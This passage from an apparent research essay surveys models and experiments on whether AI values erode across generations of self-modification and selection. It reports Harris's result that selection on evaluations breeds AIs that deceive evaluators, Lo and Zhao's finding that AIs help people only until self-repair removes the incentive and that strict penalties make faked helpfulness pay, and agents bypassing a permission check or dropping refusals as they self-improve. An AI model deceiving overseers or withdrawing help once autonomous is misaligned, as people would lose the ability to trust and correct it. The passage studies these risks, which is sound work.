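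Hanson's evidence, half a billion years of worthwhile lives, comes from creatures that needed rest, had to cooperate with near-equals, and couldn't redesign themselves. Even among people the record is mixed. Schaeffer (2025), in notes on the *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, summarises a talk which argued that harmless-looking technologies can lower welfare by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare. Schaeffer couldn't decide whether the talk was obvious or wrong, but the spread of farming seems to fit its argument.

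### Reflection and erosion

Almost nobody wants values never to change. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing most important decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral arguments, and is very worried about AIs that lock in the opinions of the 21st century. The blogger is just as opposed to letting competition decide. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future that follows a fair compromise among reasonable values would be worth less than 10% of one that follows the correct values, and that a future nobody steers would be worth less than 10% of the compromise, or under 1% of the best future.

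Those figures are guesses, and they depend on the view that small moral errors waste nearly everything, but the distinction behind them doesn't depend on the figures. If an AI stops building libraries because it learns that people prefer to read at home, its ancestors would accept that reason, because they wanted libraries for the sake of readers. If libraries disappear because the AIs that built fewer of them got copied more, the behaviour is the same, but nobody has found a reason that the ancestors would accept.

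Hanson could answer that human values never had such a reason behind them, since they also come from what happened to win. That's true, but people can examine what they inherited and decide to keep it. For example, a parent whose love for their children comes from natural selection doesn't have to approve of whatever natural selection produces next.

The harder problem is whether an agent halfway through the process could tell which kind of change it was undergoing. Its approval of the change is poor evidence, as Baker's example showed. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to AIs whose desires change only for good reasons, and only after strong evidence of alignment and a period of testing on less important decisions. But the AI's idea of a good reason can also change.

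A stored copy of the original AI could help by judging the arguments for each change, if it can understand them. An agent could also check whether the changes are suspiciously convenient. Suppose that honest reflection leads to values that are cheaper to satisfy about half the time, while erosion does so nine times in ten. If nine of a lineage's last ten changes made its values cheaper, that result is about 40 times as likely under erosion:

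(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 40.

An agent that began with no opinion either way should now be about 98% sure that its values are eroding. Real changes would be harder to count and classify, and some changes that save resources are wise, such as giving up a wasteful superstition. The check is most useful early on, because an agent that already values growth for its own sake may see the result and not want to go back.

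## What mathematical models of AI descent predict

An agent can check its lineage for suspicious changes only after they have happened. Several models from 2026 are attempts to predict such changes from how selection and imperfect copying would act on whole populations of AIs. They address whether selection among AI lineages would remove the lineages' original values, which the two sides of the debate disagree about.

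### Separating selection from imperfect copying

Selection and copying errors can change a population's values at the same time, and the Price equation separates their effects. Price (1970) presented it as a result about genes but noted that it also covers other kinds of selection. For example, if a student's chance of passing a course depends on IQ, and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enrol and those who pass.

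Suppose a population of AIs contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share xᵢ of the population, and each of its members leaves fᵢ successors on average. Let zᵢ measure how strongly the type holds some original value, such as the percentage of resources it spends on libraries. Its successors average zᵢ′, which may differ from zᵢ. The population averages of fᵢ and zᵢ are f̄ and z̄.

In the next generation, the successors of type *i* make up a share xᵢfᵢ/f̄, so the new average is

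z̄(next) = Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/f̄) zᵢ′.

Now write zᵢ′ as zᵢ + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) and subtract the old average:

Δz̄ = [Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/f̄) zᵢ − z̄] + Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/f̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

Since fᵢ/f̄ averages 1, the part in square brackets is the covariance of relative fitness with the value, which is negative when types that have more of the value leave fewer successors. This gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xᵢ (fᵢ/f̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

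The covariance is the effect of selection, and the sum is the effect of imperfect inheritance. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the inheritance term includes every change that doesn't come from some things becoming more or less common. For AIs, it would therefore include changes caused by random errors, haste and deliberate redesign.

Take the book-lover's three descendants, which spend 10%, 5% and none of their resources on libraries, and suppose their types are equally common. If they put everything else into growth, they might leave 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 successors each. The average spent on libraries starts at 5%. After one generation of perfect copying it is

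(1.8 × 10% + 1.9 × 5% + 2.0 × 0%) / 5.7 ≈ 4.82%,

so selection has removed about 0.18 percentage points. If every successor also spends 2% less on libraries than its maker did, imperfect inheritance removes another 0.10 points.

The inheritance term can also be positive. If builders compared their successors with a stored record and restored some of what had gone missing, they could hold the average at 5%. Each successor would have to spend about 3.6% more on libraries than its maker, so the most devoted type would go from 10% to 10.36%. But a proportional increase leaves the type that spends nothing at zero, and that type still grows fastest. As it spread, the others would have to make larger and larger corrections to keep the average at 5%.

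The Price equation describes evolutionary change but does not predict it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that the equation's two sides hold the same information in different forms, and that the covariance between a trait and fitness may be different in the next generation. To predict anything, a model also has to specify what determines fitness and what successors each type will build.

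### Harris's tree of programs

Kenneth Harris, of University College London, supplies both in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026). He starts from a well-known special case of the Price equation. If the quantity *z* is fitness itself and copying is perfect, then

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄.

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. This is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection.

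The theorem doesn't hold when copying is imperfect. Suppose one type leaves three offspring, half of which don't work, and another leaves two that always work. The first type loses because it has only 1.5 working offspring on average. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a broad plateau of fairly good designs can beat a narrow peak where any small error is ruinous. Harris cites experiments on viruses that confirmed the prediction.

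Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces mutation with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design. No branch leads back to an earlier program, which seems reasonable because the number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has more than 2.4 trillion digits.

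Two quantities determine what happens on the tree:

- *Qₙₘ*, the design probability, is the chance that program *m* designs program *n* when it designs a successor.
- *fₘ*, the fitness, is the amount of computing power that people give to the successors of program *m*.

If *yₘ* is the amount of program *m* in one generation, the amount of program *n* in the next is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t), summed over all *m*.

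In matrix form this is y(t + 1) = Ay(t), where A = QF and F is a matrix with the fitnesses on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose there are 10 copies of a program with fitness 2, and it designs successor C 70% of the time and D 30% of the time. The next generation has 14 copies of C and 6 of D. If people then give C a fitness of 1 and D a fitness of 3, the 14 copies of C produce 14 successors and the 6 copies of D produce 18.

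People set *f*, because they decide which programs get to run, but they don't control *Q*, which follows from how each program works. So Harris's AIs are domesticated in the sense used in the dog-breeding objection to Hendrycks. The model is useful partly because it shows what can go wrong even when people do the selecting.

### Lineages that lose by winning early

What matters over many generations is the success of a program's whole line. Let Zₙ(s) be the size of program *n*'s lineage after *s* generations, starting from one copy. Harris defines the lineage exponent as

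gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as *s* grows,

which is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. (Some lineages fluctuate so wildly that there is no such limit, and Harris then uses upper and lower bounds.)

Suppose one program has a fitness of 4 but its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but its descendants all have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first lineage has 4 members and the second has 2⁹ = 512. Their exponents are 1 and 2, so the first lineage's share of the population shrinks toward zero.

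A careful builder whose lineage grows by a factor of 1.9 per generation beats a hasty one whose lineage grows by 2.0 if 10% of the hasty one's successors don't work, since 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. But suppose those 10% work and have only stopped caring about books. If people give them the same resources as before, the hasty lineage still doubles each generation and wins. Foresight raises the lineage exponent only when it improves successors' fitness.

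A descendant's exponent also can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. Where every exponent exists, evolution works by winnowing. Some programs in each generation have lost part of the original potential, and in the long run their shares all shrink toward zero.

Fitness doesn't have to rise, however. If each program can design only one successor, fitness could go from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on toward zero. Selection can't prevent the decline because there is never more than one program to choose from. In the Price equation, the covariance is zero in every generation and all the change comes through inheritance. A single ruling power that built one successor at a time would be in this position, escaping selection but having no protection against its own design mistakes.

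### What exact copying preserves

Harris's remedy for falling fitness is a condition called "η-locking" (eta-locking), which requires every program to have at least a fixed, nonzero chance η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and designs only further locked copies.

If η-locking holds and the fitness that programs can reach has a finite upper limit *f\**, then average fitness converges to *f\**, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness arbitrarily close to it.

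To see why, suppose *f\** is 2 and η is 1%, and take a threshold slightly below the limit, such as 1.99. Some program with fitness above the threshold will eventually appear and leave a locked copy, whose line then grows by a factor of more than 1.99 in every generation. Everything outside the group of locked programs above the threshold grows by a factor of at most 1.99. Programs with fitness of 1.99 or less can't grow faster than that. If an unlocked program has higher fitness, at least 1% of its successors join the locked group, so the rest grow by a factor of at most 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for thresholds closer to 2.

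The theorem sets no time limit. If the best locked line starts as one millionth of the population and multiplies by 2.00 each generation while the rest multiply by 1.99, it needs about 2,760 generations to match the rest in number. The theorem fails if fitness has no upper limit, because new programs can keep appearing that are fit enough to vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies. A large share of these new programs' offspring may be useless.

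η-locking fills the world with perfect copies of whichever program scored highest, so it protects the original values only if no program that lacks them can score higher. Suppose the founder of a lineage loves books and has a fitness of 1.96, and one of its successors doesn't care about books and has a fitness of 2. Both leave locked copies. The founder's copies love books forever, but their share of the population shrinks in the same way as that of the faithful lineage that grew 2% slower than its rival.

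A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires each program to have at least an η chance of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. Average fitness can then go up and down forever, but its long-run geometric mean can't fall below η × *f\**, which is a tenth of the best possible fitness when η is 10%.

### Usefulness and deception

People could try to make fitness match what they want. Harris defines μ(f) as the average usefulness to people of programs with fitness *f*. If μ is bounded and continuous, then under η-locking with limited fitness, the population's expected usefulness converges to μ(f\*).

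The population's usefulness settles at that of the fittest programs, which may be well below the greatest usefulness available. Suppose usefulness rises to 10 at a fitness of 1.5, then falls to 4 at the maximum fitness of 2, because the last gains in fitness come from telling people what they want to hear. The population's usefulness then rises to 10 before falling to 4 and staying there.

Even that result fails if there is no limit to how much harm a program can do. Suppose that all but one in a million programs are worth 10 each, and the exception is worth −1 billion. The average is then about −990, so selection can make harmful programs extremely rare and still leave the average negative.

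Harris also considers deception directly. Each program has a capability *c* and a way of deceiving its evaluators *d*, and its fitness is the sum of what the two earn:

f = f_C(c) + f_D(d).

Programs design the parts of their successors that determine capability and deception independently. If capability can add at most 8 to fitness and deception at most 2, the maximum fitness is 10. Under η-locking with limited fitness, average fitness converges to 10, which requires both capability and deception to reach their maximum. Evolution therefore produces AIs that are both very capable and very deceptive.

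The conclusion follows from adding the two parts. If evaluators caught enough deceivers that deception lost resources on average, *f_D* would be negative and selection would work against deception, as it did against dogs that bit people. Harris suggests giving AIs resources for their performance on well-defined computational tasks, so that there is no human judge to deceive. He acknowledges that AIs could still find ways to score well on such tasks without doing what their designers intended. Another drawback is that nobody has an objective test for caring about people, so a contest based only on objective tests would not support that value.

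### Why selection might favour helping people

In Harris's model, people hand out resources but never react to what AIs do for them. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of the MIT Laboratory for Financial Engineering, add that reaction in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). They call an AI aligned if it spends some of its resources on a service to people. The definition doesn't depend on the AI's reasons for doing so.

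Helping uses up a fraction *c* of the resources an AI would otherwise spend on copying itself. That alone would make helpful AIs die out, even if their work made people much richer, because unhelpful lineages would benefit just as much from that wealth. But copies of one model share parameters and infrastructure, so they can all fail together. This happens with probability *p* in each generation, and the copies then need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore the AIs that helped, helping makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure.

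Suppose that people judge perfectly who helped and that AIs can't repair themselves. Let *a* be the share of a lineage's copies that help. In a normal generation, the lineage multiplies by m(1 − ca), where *m* is the growth of a lineage that never helps. In a failure it multiplies by ha, where *h* is the number of copies people can restore for each helpful one. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

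(1 − p) log[m(1 − ca)] + p log(ha).

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives

p/a = (1 − p)c / (1 − ca), and therefore a = p/c.

With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, selection favours a lineage in which half of the copies help. A lineage with no helpers grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage in which every copy helps survives failures best, but it loses the full 10% in each generation without a failure, and on average it grows about 1.7% more slowly than the half-and-half lineage.

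The result depends on how accurately people judge which AIs to restore. If they are right 90% of the time, the favoured share falls from 50% to 38%, because people also restore some unhelpful AIs that gave up nothing to help. Below about 74% accuracy, selection favours no helping at all.

It also depends on copies of the same model acting independently, which they may not do. Lo and Zhao show that if all the copies in a lineage act together, selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same numbers and perfect judgement, selection favours full alignment as long as AIs can't repair themselves.

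### How autonomy removes the incentive

Insurance is worth less to someone who can pay for their own repairs. Let *u* be the number of copies an AI lineage can restore by itself, as a fraction of what people can restore. If people judge perfectly, the favoured share becomes

a = p/c − (1 − p)u.

In the example this is 0.5 − 0.95*u*, which reaches zero when *u* is about 0.53, so the incentive ends once AIs have about half of people's ability to repair them. If all the copies in a lineage act together, alignment drops from full to none when *u* is only about 0.16.

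Autonomy can arise in two ways. First, a lineage can put resources into its own repair systems. Once these restore more copies per unit of resources than helping people does, selection favours them instead, and the favoured share of helpers drops to zero in a single step. Second, the AI population can outgrow people's capacity to restore copies, which requires no new technology. Suppose people can restore a fixed total number of copies, and *u* starts at 0.1, so that about 40% of copies help. If the AI population grows sixfold, people can restore only a sixth as many copies per AI, *u* rises to 0.6, and the incentive to help disappears.

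People might also stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful AIs, because judging takes effort and everyone benefits from it whether or not they do any themselves. Lo and Zhao treat the habit of judging as an inherited trait that selection can remove over human generations. That seems a strange way to describe institutions, which can raise taxes to pay for inspectors, but the free-rider problem is real.

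Rewarding helpful AIs all the time is a more reliable incentive than only rescuing them in emergencies. If people judge perfectly which AIs are helpful, and the reward at least makes up for what an AI loses by helping, selection favours full alignment. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% of an AI's normal output is enough to offset a 10% loss.

Punishing unhelpful AIs works less well than one might expect. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping costs 10%, faking helpfulness costs 15%, escaping the inspectors costs 20%, and inspectors misjudge 10% of the AIs that don't fake or escape. Real helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an offender's successors. With a penalty of 90%, a helpful AI keeps

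0.90 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.82

of the normal number, because inspectors sometimes punish it by mistake. A faker keeps 0.85. This adds something to Harris's result about deception, since here stricter punishment is what makes deception pay.

Even where some helping persists, it may be too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of settings, with no regular rewards and no self-repair. In 2.4% of them, the favoured share was enough to keep an ever-growing AI population from shrinking the human one. With rewards of 20%, the figure was 36.4%. Nobody knows which settings are realistic, so these percentages aren't estimates of people's chances of survival.

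### Fast and slow erosion

Suppose that people have used their control over AIs to make nearly all of them helpful, and then lose that control. If people also restore AIs without regard to who helped, and pay no rewards, helping brings no advantage and still has its cost. With *c* = 0.05, the number of fully aligned AIs relative to fully unhelpful ones falls by 5% in each normal generation. After 50 generations it is

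0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

of what it was. Fifty generations would take 25 years if each lasted six months, which Lo and Zhao count as one human generation.

The 0.077 is the factor that multiplies the ratio of aligned to unhelpful AIs over fifty generations, not the share of AIs that remain aligned. If nine in ten AIs were aligned at the start, there would be nine aligned AIs for each unhelpful one. Fifty generations later there would be about 0.69 for each, so 41% of the population would still be aligned.

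Erosion takes far longer in three other cases that Lo and Zhao simulated. People again lose control of a largely aligned population, but they still preferentially restore helpful AIs, so selection favours some helping. The long-run aligned shares are 48%, 20% and 38%, but the average over the first 50 generations is at least 87% in all three cases. The aligned share typically takes between 600 and 2,200 generations to come close to its long-run value.

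The speed depends on how much a lineage gains by helping less. In the fast case, a lineage that never helps gains the full 5% in each normal generation, however rare helpfulness has become. In the slow cases, the gain shrinks as the population approaches the favoured share. With the earlier numbers, a lineage in which half the copies help grows only about 0.09% faster per generation than one in which 60% help, so its size relative to the other takes about 740 generations to double.

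So a slow start is weak evidence that values are safe. Anyone who inspected the 20% case during its first 50 generations would usually find a population still mostly aligned. But 2,200 generations of six months each would take 1,100 years, which leaves plenty of time to change the incentives. If AIs replaced themselves every week, the same number of generations would take 42 years.

### When AIs learn and plan

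In all these models, change happens because some types multiply faster than others. Boudry and Friederich objected that advanced AIs would plan their successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. Lo and Zhao (2026) test a simple form of planning in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

Each lineage in this model chooses between two actions, and at first the best policy is to take one of them 40% of the time. The environment then changes so that 60% is best, and only one AI in 10,000 already behaves that way. With selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth it has lost. If AIs can also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on what they learned, it needs 22. If they can also try out a variant of themselves in each generation before learning, it needs about six.

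This speed helps only if the test for choosing variants has the right target. Lo and Zhao prove that with the wrong target, trying more variants only brings a lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its test scores keep improving. Suppose the best policy is 60% but the test rewards 55%. The searching lineage would be almost exactly at 55% within about a dozen generations. The rare AIs that already behave correctly would grow only about 0.5% faster per generation, so they would need about 1,800 generations to catch up.

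This answers part of Boudry and Friederich's objection. Planning can change values faster than blind selection, and toward whatever the planner tests for. But it could equally help an AI preserve its values. If the AI had an accurate test for its original values, searching through many designs would help it find a successor that passed. The outcome depends on how good the test is, so the argument for value erosion still depends on its first premise, that a successor's values are hard to check.

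Learning raises a further problem, because an AI may later lose what it learned. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AIs that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of copies choose the task and 20% obey the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

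An AI can learn these proportions by keeping count of what people reward, but later training can undo what it learned. Suppose it has seen people reward the rule 80 times and the task 20 times. If its developers then train it only on tasks, the two counts are equal after 60 rounds. If it had seen 800 and 200, this would take 600 rounds. More experience therefore makes a value last longer without making it permanent, and an AI with a limited memory loses it sooner. An AI with a built-in absolute prohibition would avoid this, but Brennan and colleagues note that it could never correct a mistaken rule.

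### A simulation of evolving alignment

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a score for how good it looks on an alignment test and a true value for how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with better scores get copied more, and the true values have no direct effect on which models get copied.

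The share of beliefs that ended up deceptive depended mostly on how closely scores matched true values. It was about 35% when the two were unrelated and zero when they matched perfectly. Without mutation, stronger selection made models settle on their final beliefs sooner but had little effect on how deceptive those beliefs were.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: one good, one fairly neutral, and one that scored well but did harm. With only 10% of beliefs drawn from the harmful cluster, about 32% of those in the final population were deceptive. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 32% also includes beliefs from the neutral cluster, which is centred on a true value only just above zero and so contains some beliefs that score well and do harm.

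The most useful results concern what evaluators can do. Eicher found that adaptive tests, which target common deceptive beliefs, lowered the average true value when used alone. Steadily improving the match between scores and true values reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the models' scores. Only a combination of adaptive tests, improving evaluators and mutation raised true value and reduced deception (by 8.7 points) while keeping scores about the same. Eicher compared each measure only with a baseline and didn't test them in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three were necessary.

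Eicher's simulation, like Harris's proof, shows that selecting on appearances can preserve deception, but the effects are milder in the simulation. Harris proves where a population ends up after unlimited time, if suitable programs are reachable. Without mutation, Eicher's models can only reshuffle the beliefs they started with, and many runs settle early on a mixed set.

### Goals, rivals and foresight

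Each of these models leaves out something that matters to the debate:

| Model | What stands in for values | Rivals | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Fitness and usefulness to people | Programs compete for resources but never react to each other | None |
| Lo and Zhao, on people and AIs | The chance that a copy helps people | Lineages compete, and people respond to them | None |
| Lo and Zhao, on planning | Closeness to a target behaviour | One lineage adapts while another already behaves correctly | AIs choose how many variants to try, but not the target |
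| Brennan and colleagues | How often a copy obeys a rule | Policies differ in how fast they grow | AIs learn from past rewards |
| Eicher | Beliefs with a test score and a true value | Models compete through their scores | None, though evaluators can adapt |

These models include no AI that behaves one way during the competition in order to do something else afterwards. This omission matters because the strongest reply to the argument for value erosion is that capable agents would do exactly that. An AI that wants libraries but builds none until the competition ends has the same fitness as one that will never want any. In the Price equation, building libraries during the competition has a negative covariance with fitness, so selection removes that behaviour. Selection doesn't remove the desire for libraries if all the agents who have it are patient, because its covariance with fitness is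 then zero. The models mostly predict behaviour, and their results apply to goals only to the extent that having a goal makes an agent compete less well.

How long the original values last therefore depends mostly on the size of that handicap. A lineage that grows 5% more slowly than its rivals in each generation halves in relative size in about 14 generations. With a 0.1% handicap, this takes about 690 generations. If the handicap were one part in a trillion, the figure Shulman gave for the slowdown of his space probes, it would take about 700 billion generations.

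Foresight could also make things worse, because an AI that understood Lo and Zhao's model might help people only until it could repair itself. But AIs with such foresight could see that they were in a race nobody wanted, and agree to stop it. Harris leaves out communication, coalitions and strategic responses between lineages, so his theorems don't show how likely such an agreement would be.

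## What experiments show about values kept through rounds of self-modification

The mathematical models assume a given degree of resemblance between successors and their makers. Researchers have begun to measure that resemblance in real systems and to study whether competition weakens it.

Researchers use "drift" for several things. A coding agent may gradually stop following its instructions during a long task, but it starts the next task as it was before. An agent may also rewrite its own memory, tools or parameters, and carry the change into everything it does later. And a model may produce the training data for a successor that turns out different. Only the second and third kinds can build up over generations, because they outlast the task.

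The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two coding agents that find a way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score with it and uses it again, and a model trained on that agent's work may learn the same workaround.

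### Drift within a single task

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents kept following a rule over 12 steps of work. The agents ran on three small commercial models from 2025: GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each rule favoured one value over another. For example, one rule was to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient for testing, and the opposite rule was not to. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments opposing the rule, some of them friendly tips from colleagues and others warnings from auditors. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

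The agents drifted mostly towards security and privacy. GPT-5 mini was instructed to skip a security check to save time, but was urged in comments to do the check. It broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth step it did so in every run. It hardly drifted under the opposite rule. The main exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which was instructed to anonymise user records but sometimes exported them in full after complaints in the comments about lost accuracy.

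This is not much like value erosion. The agents departed from an instruction, and usually moved towards values that they had learned in training. If anything, the result suggests that trained values last longer under pressure than written rules do. (It also means that anyone who can add comments to the code can use an agent's values to turn it against its instructions.)

### Agents that rewrite themselves

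Changes an agent makes to itself are more worrying because it keeps them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured agents' safety before and after the agents had improved themselves in various ways.

In one method, Absolute Zero, a model changes its own parameters by inventing coding problems, solving them and learning from the results. Every model the researchers tested became less safe after this training, even though the invented problems contained nothing openly harmful. When they trained two of the models for 200 steps and tested them every ten, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training reversed only part of the decline. In one model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

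Other agents change their notes instead of their parameters. SE-Agent writes down strategies from past coding work and reads them before new work. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of them.

Losses of this kind can also be sudden. A simulated customer service agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Its rate of unsafe answers jumped at round 60, so testing it at round 50 would not have revealed the problem.

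A third method rearranged the steps of an agent's work. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for the arrangement with the best coding score, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement just wrote three answers and combined them into one, which seems harmless, but when someone asked for malicious code, the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous. Adding a safety reminder at that step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

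The researchers also had agents build tools for one task and reuse them in a riskier one. Across eight leading models of the time, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents took in outside software containing hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.28% of it. These look like failures to check rather than changes in values, and the same model refused 69.0% when it was asked to check.

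Refusing harmful requests is a narrow measure of values, since a model that refuses less may only have got into the habit of finishing whatever it starts. Still, a process that rewarded performance and ignored caution was enough to make these agents refuse less, even though they had no rivals and nobody was trying to make them less cautious.

An agent can also lose a good habit because the habit hasn't paid off lately. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. They then gave it up to five rounds of easy problems that it could usually solve without the tool. Using the tool cost 0.7 points, and answering directly cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On hard problems, then, the tool was worth its extra cost if it raised the chance of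 a correct answer by more than

(0.7 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.1,

or ten percentage points.

The parameters stayed fixed, but the model could read a record of its earlier results. After five rounds, one specially trained version's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%. A version without the special training lost less accuracy, going from 54.8% to 50.3%. The trained model had applied a conclusion that was right for easy problems to hard ones. Deleting the record would presumably restore its tool use, unless a successor had already learned from the model's behaviour.

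### What a student inherits from its teacher

In these experiments, the closest thing to a new generation is a model that learns from another model's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They train a student on those numbers and then ask it about animals. If the trait was passed on, the student favours cats more than it did before.

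*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) extends the test to favourite actors and politicians, and also uses chess moves in place of numbers. It includes a control student that learns from an unmodified model, to distinguish inheritance from the ordinary effects of training.

An AI could therefore pass on a trait without meaning to, and removing every mention of the trait from the training data might not prevent it. But the effect is most reliable when teacher and student started out as the same model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it doesn't appear when they come from different ones. This may be partly because the training data consisted of numbers, since Aden-Ali and colleagues have passed a trait between different kinds of model through ordinary language. If traits could pass only through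 numbers and similar data, a successor with a really new design might inherit very little this way.

The copying is also inexact. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show a trait related to the teacher's. The paper records these effects in a matrix with a row for each teacher's trait and a column for each possible student answer. The matrix is like a small, measured version of the design probabilities in Harris's model, though it covers traits such as a favourite colour.

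Abilities also get lost between generations, and the weaker ones seem to be lost first. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) compares a parent that could answer 79 of 100 factual questions with a child that could answer 28. The child kept half of the facts that the parent was surest of and a quarter of the others. If values behaved similarly, which nobody has shown, a successor would be more likely to keep its maker's strong inclinations than its weak ones, as Baker suspected.

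### Ten generations of owls

Most studies of subliminal learning stop after one student model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues continued for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls, then had each copy write number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model learned from those sequences and wrote new ones to train the next copy, and so on. A filter removed everything except digits and punctuation, so only the first three copies trained on text about owls.

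The researchers asked every model the same 20 questions about animals. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned them in 300 answers. From the first generation to the tenth, the average fraction kept per generation was

(0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90,

a loss of about 10% each time. But the loss slowed down, from about 14% per generation in the first half to about 7% in the second. So these lineages don't fit the simplest calculation of value erosion, in which every generation loses the same fraction. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually vanish or level off.

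Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced a lot of usable data, which probably makes inheritance look more reliable than it is. Some teachers with identical training wrote so many words among their numbers that the filter removed about 98% of their output, and one lineage that began with such a teacher lost the preference for owls. All of these teachers had mentioned owls in every answer, so their behaviour didn't show how much of their data would pass the filter.

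The preference lasted better inside the models than in what they wrote. Training on owls had shifted the teachers' internal activity in a particular direction, and the researchers measured how far each later model had shifted the same way. In the tenth generation, the shift was still about half as large as in the teachers. Without the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls entirely, but the internal shift was still present on every question. Adding that shift to an untreated model made it mention owls in about 19% of its answers.

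An inspector who only reads answers could therefore conclude that a trait was gone while the lineage still carried it. The internal test would detect the trait, but only if the inspector knows which trait to look for and has the original teachers for comparison. This is another reason to store the founder of a lineage, besides being able to ask for its opinion.

### When inherited traits grow stronger

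Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tracked seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious belief in luck, through as many as 20 rounds in which each model wrote training data for the next. The data could express the trait openly. With enough data, some traits held steady in every round, but in most other runs they faded.

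Traits rarely grew. Of 270 runs in which models learned from documents their predecessors had written, only 12 showed growth, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale from the fourth round on. Small changes could also prevent growth. In one set-up, the belief in luck grew when the first model learned it from 24 examples but fell almost to zero with 26. Growth also usually ruined the models' writing. One lineage became so superstitious that its answers were mostly lucky emojis.

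Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model and, in each round, taught it to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. This imitates users who always like the newest version best, and it pushes every round in the same direction, as selection does. When the researchers instead started each round from the original model, traits mostly stopped growing.

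Developers could already restart from the original model before each round. This wouldn't stop a good trait from fading, because a fresh model learns only what its training data contains. It would also discard whatever earlier rounds had added to the parameters, so a developer with a rival close behind would be tempted to continue from the latest version.

### Letting a model choose

In all these lineages, people designed the procedure and the models only supplied data. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked models what they would do if the choice were theirs. They trained versions of each of five open-weight models to describe themselves in different ways, for example as a set of parameters, a goal, a set of preferences or a family of models. The training text contained no wishes or plans.

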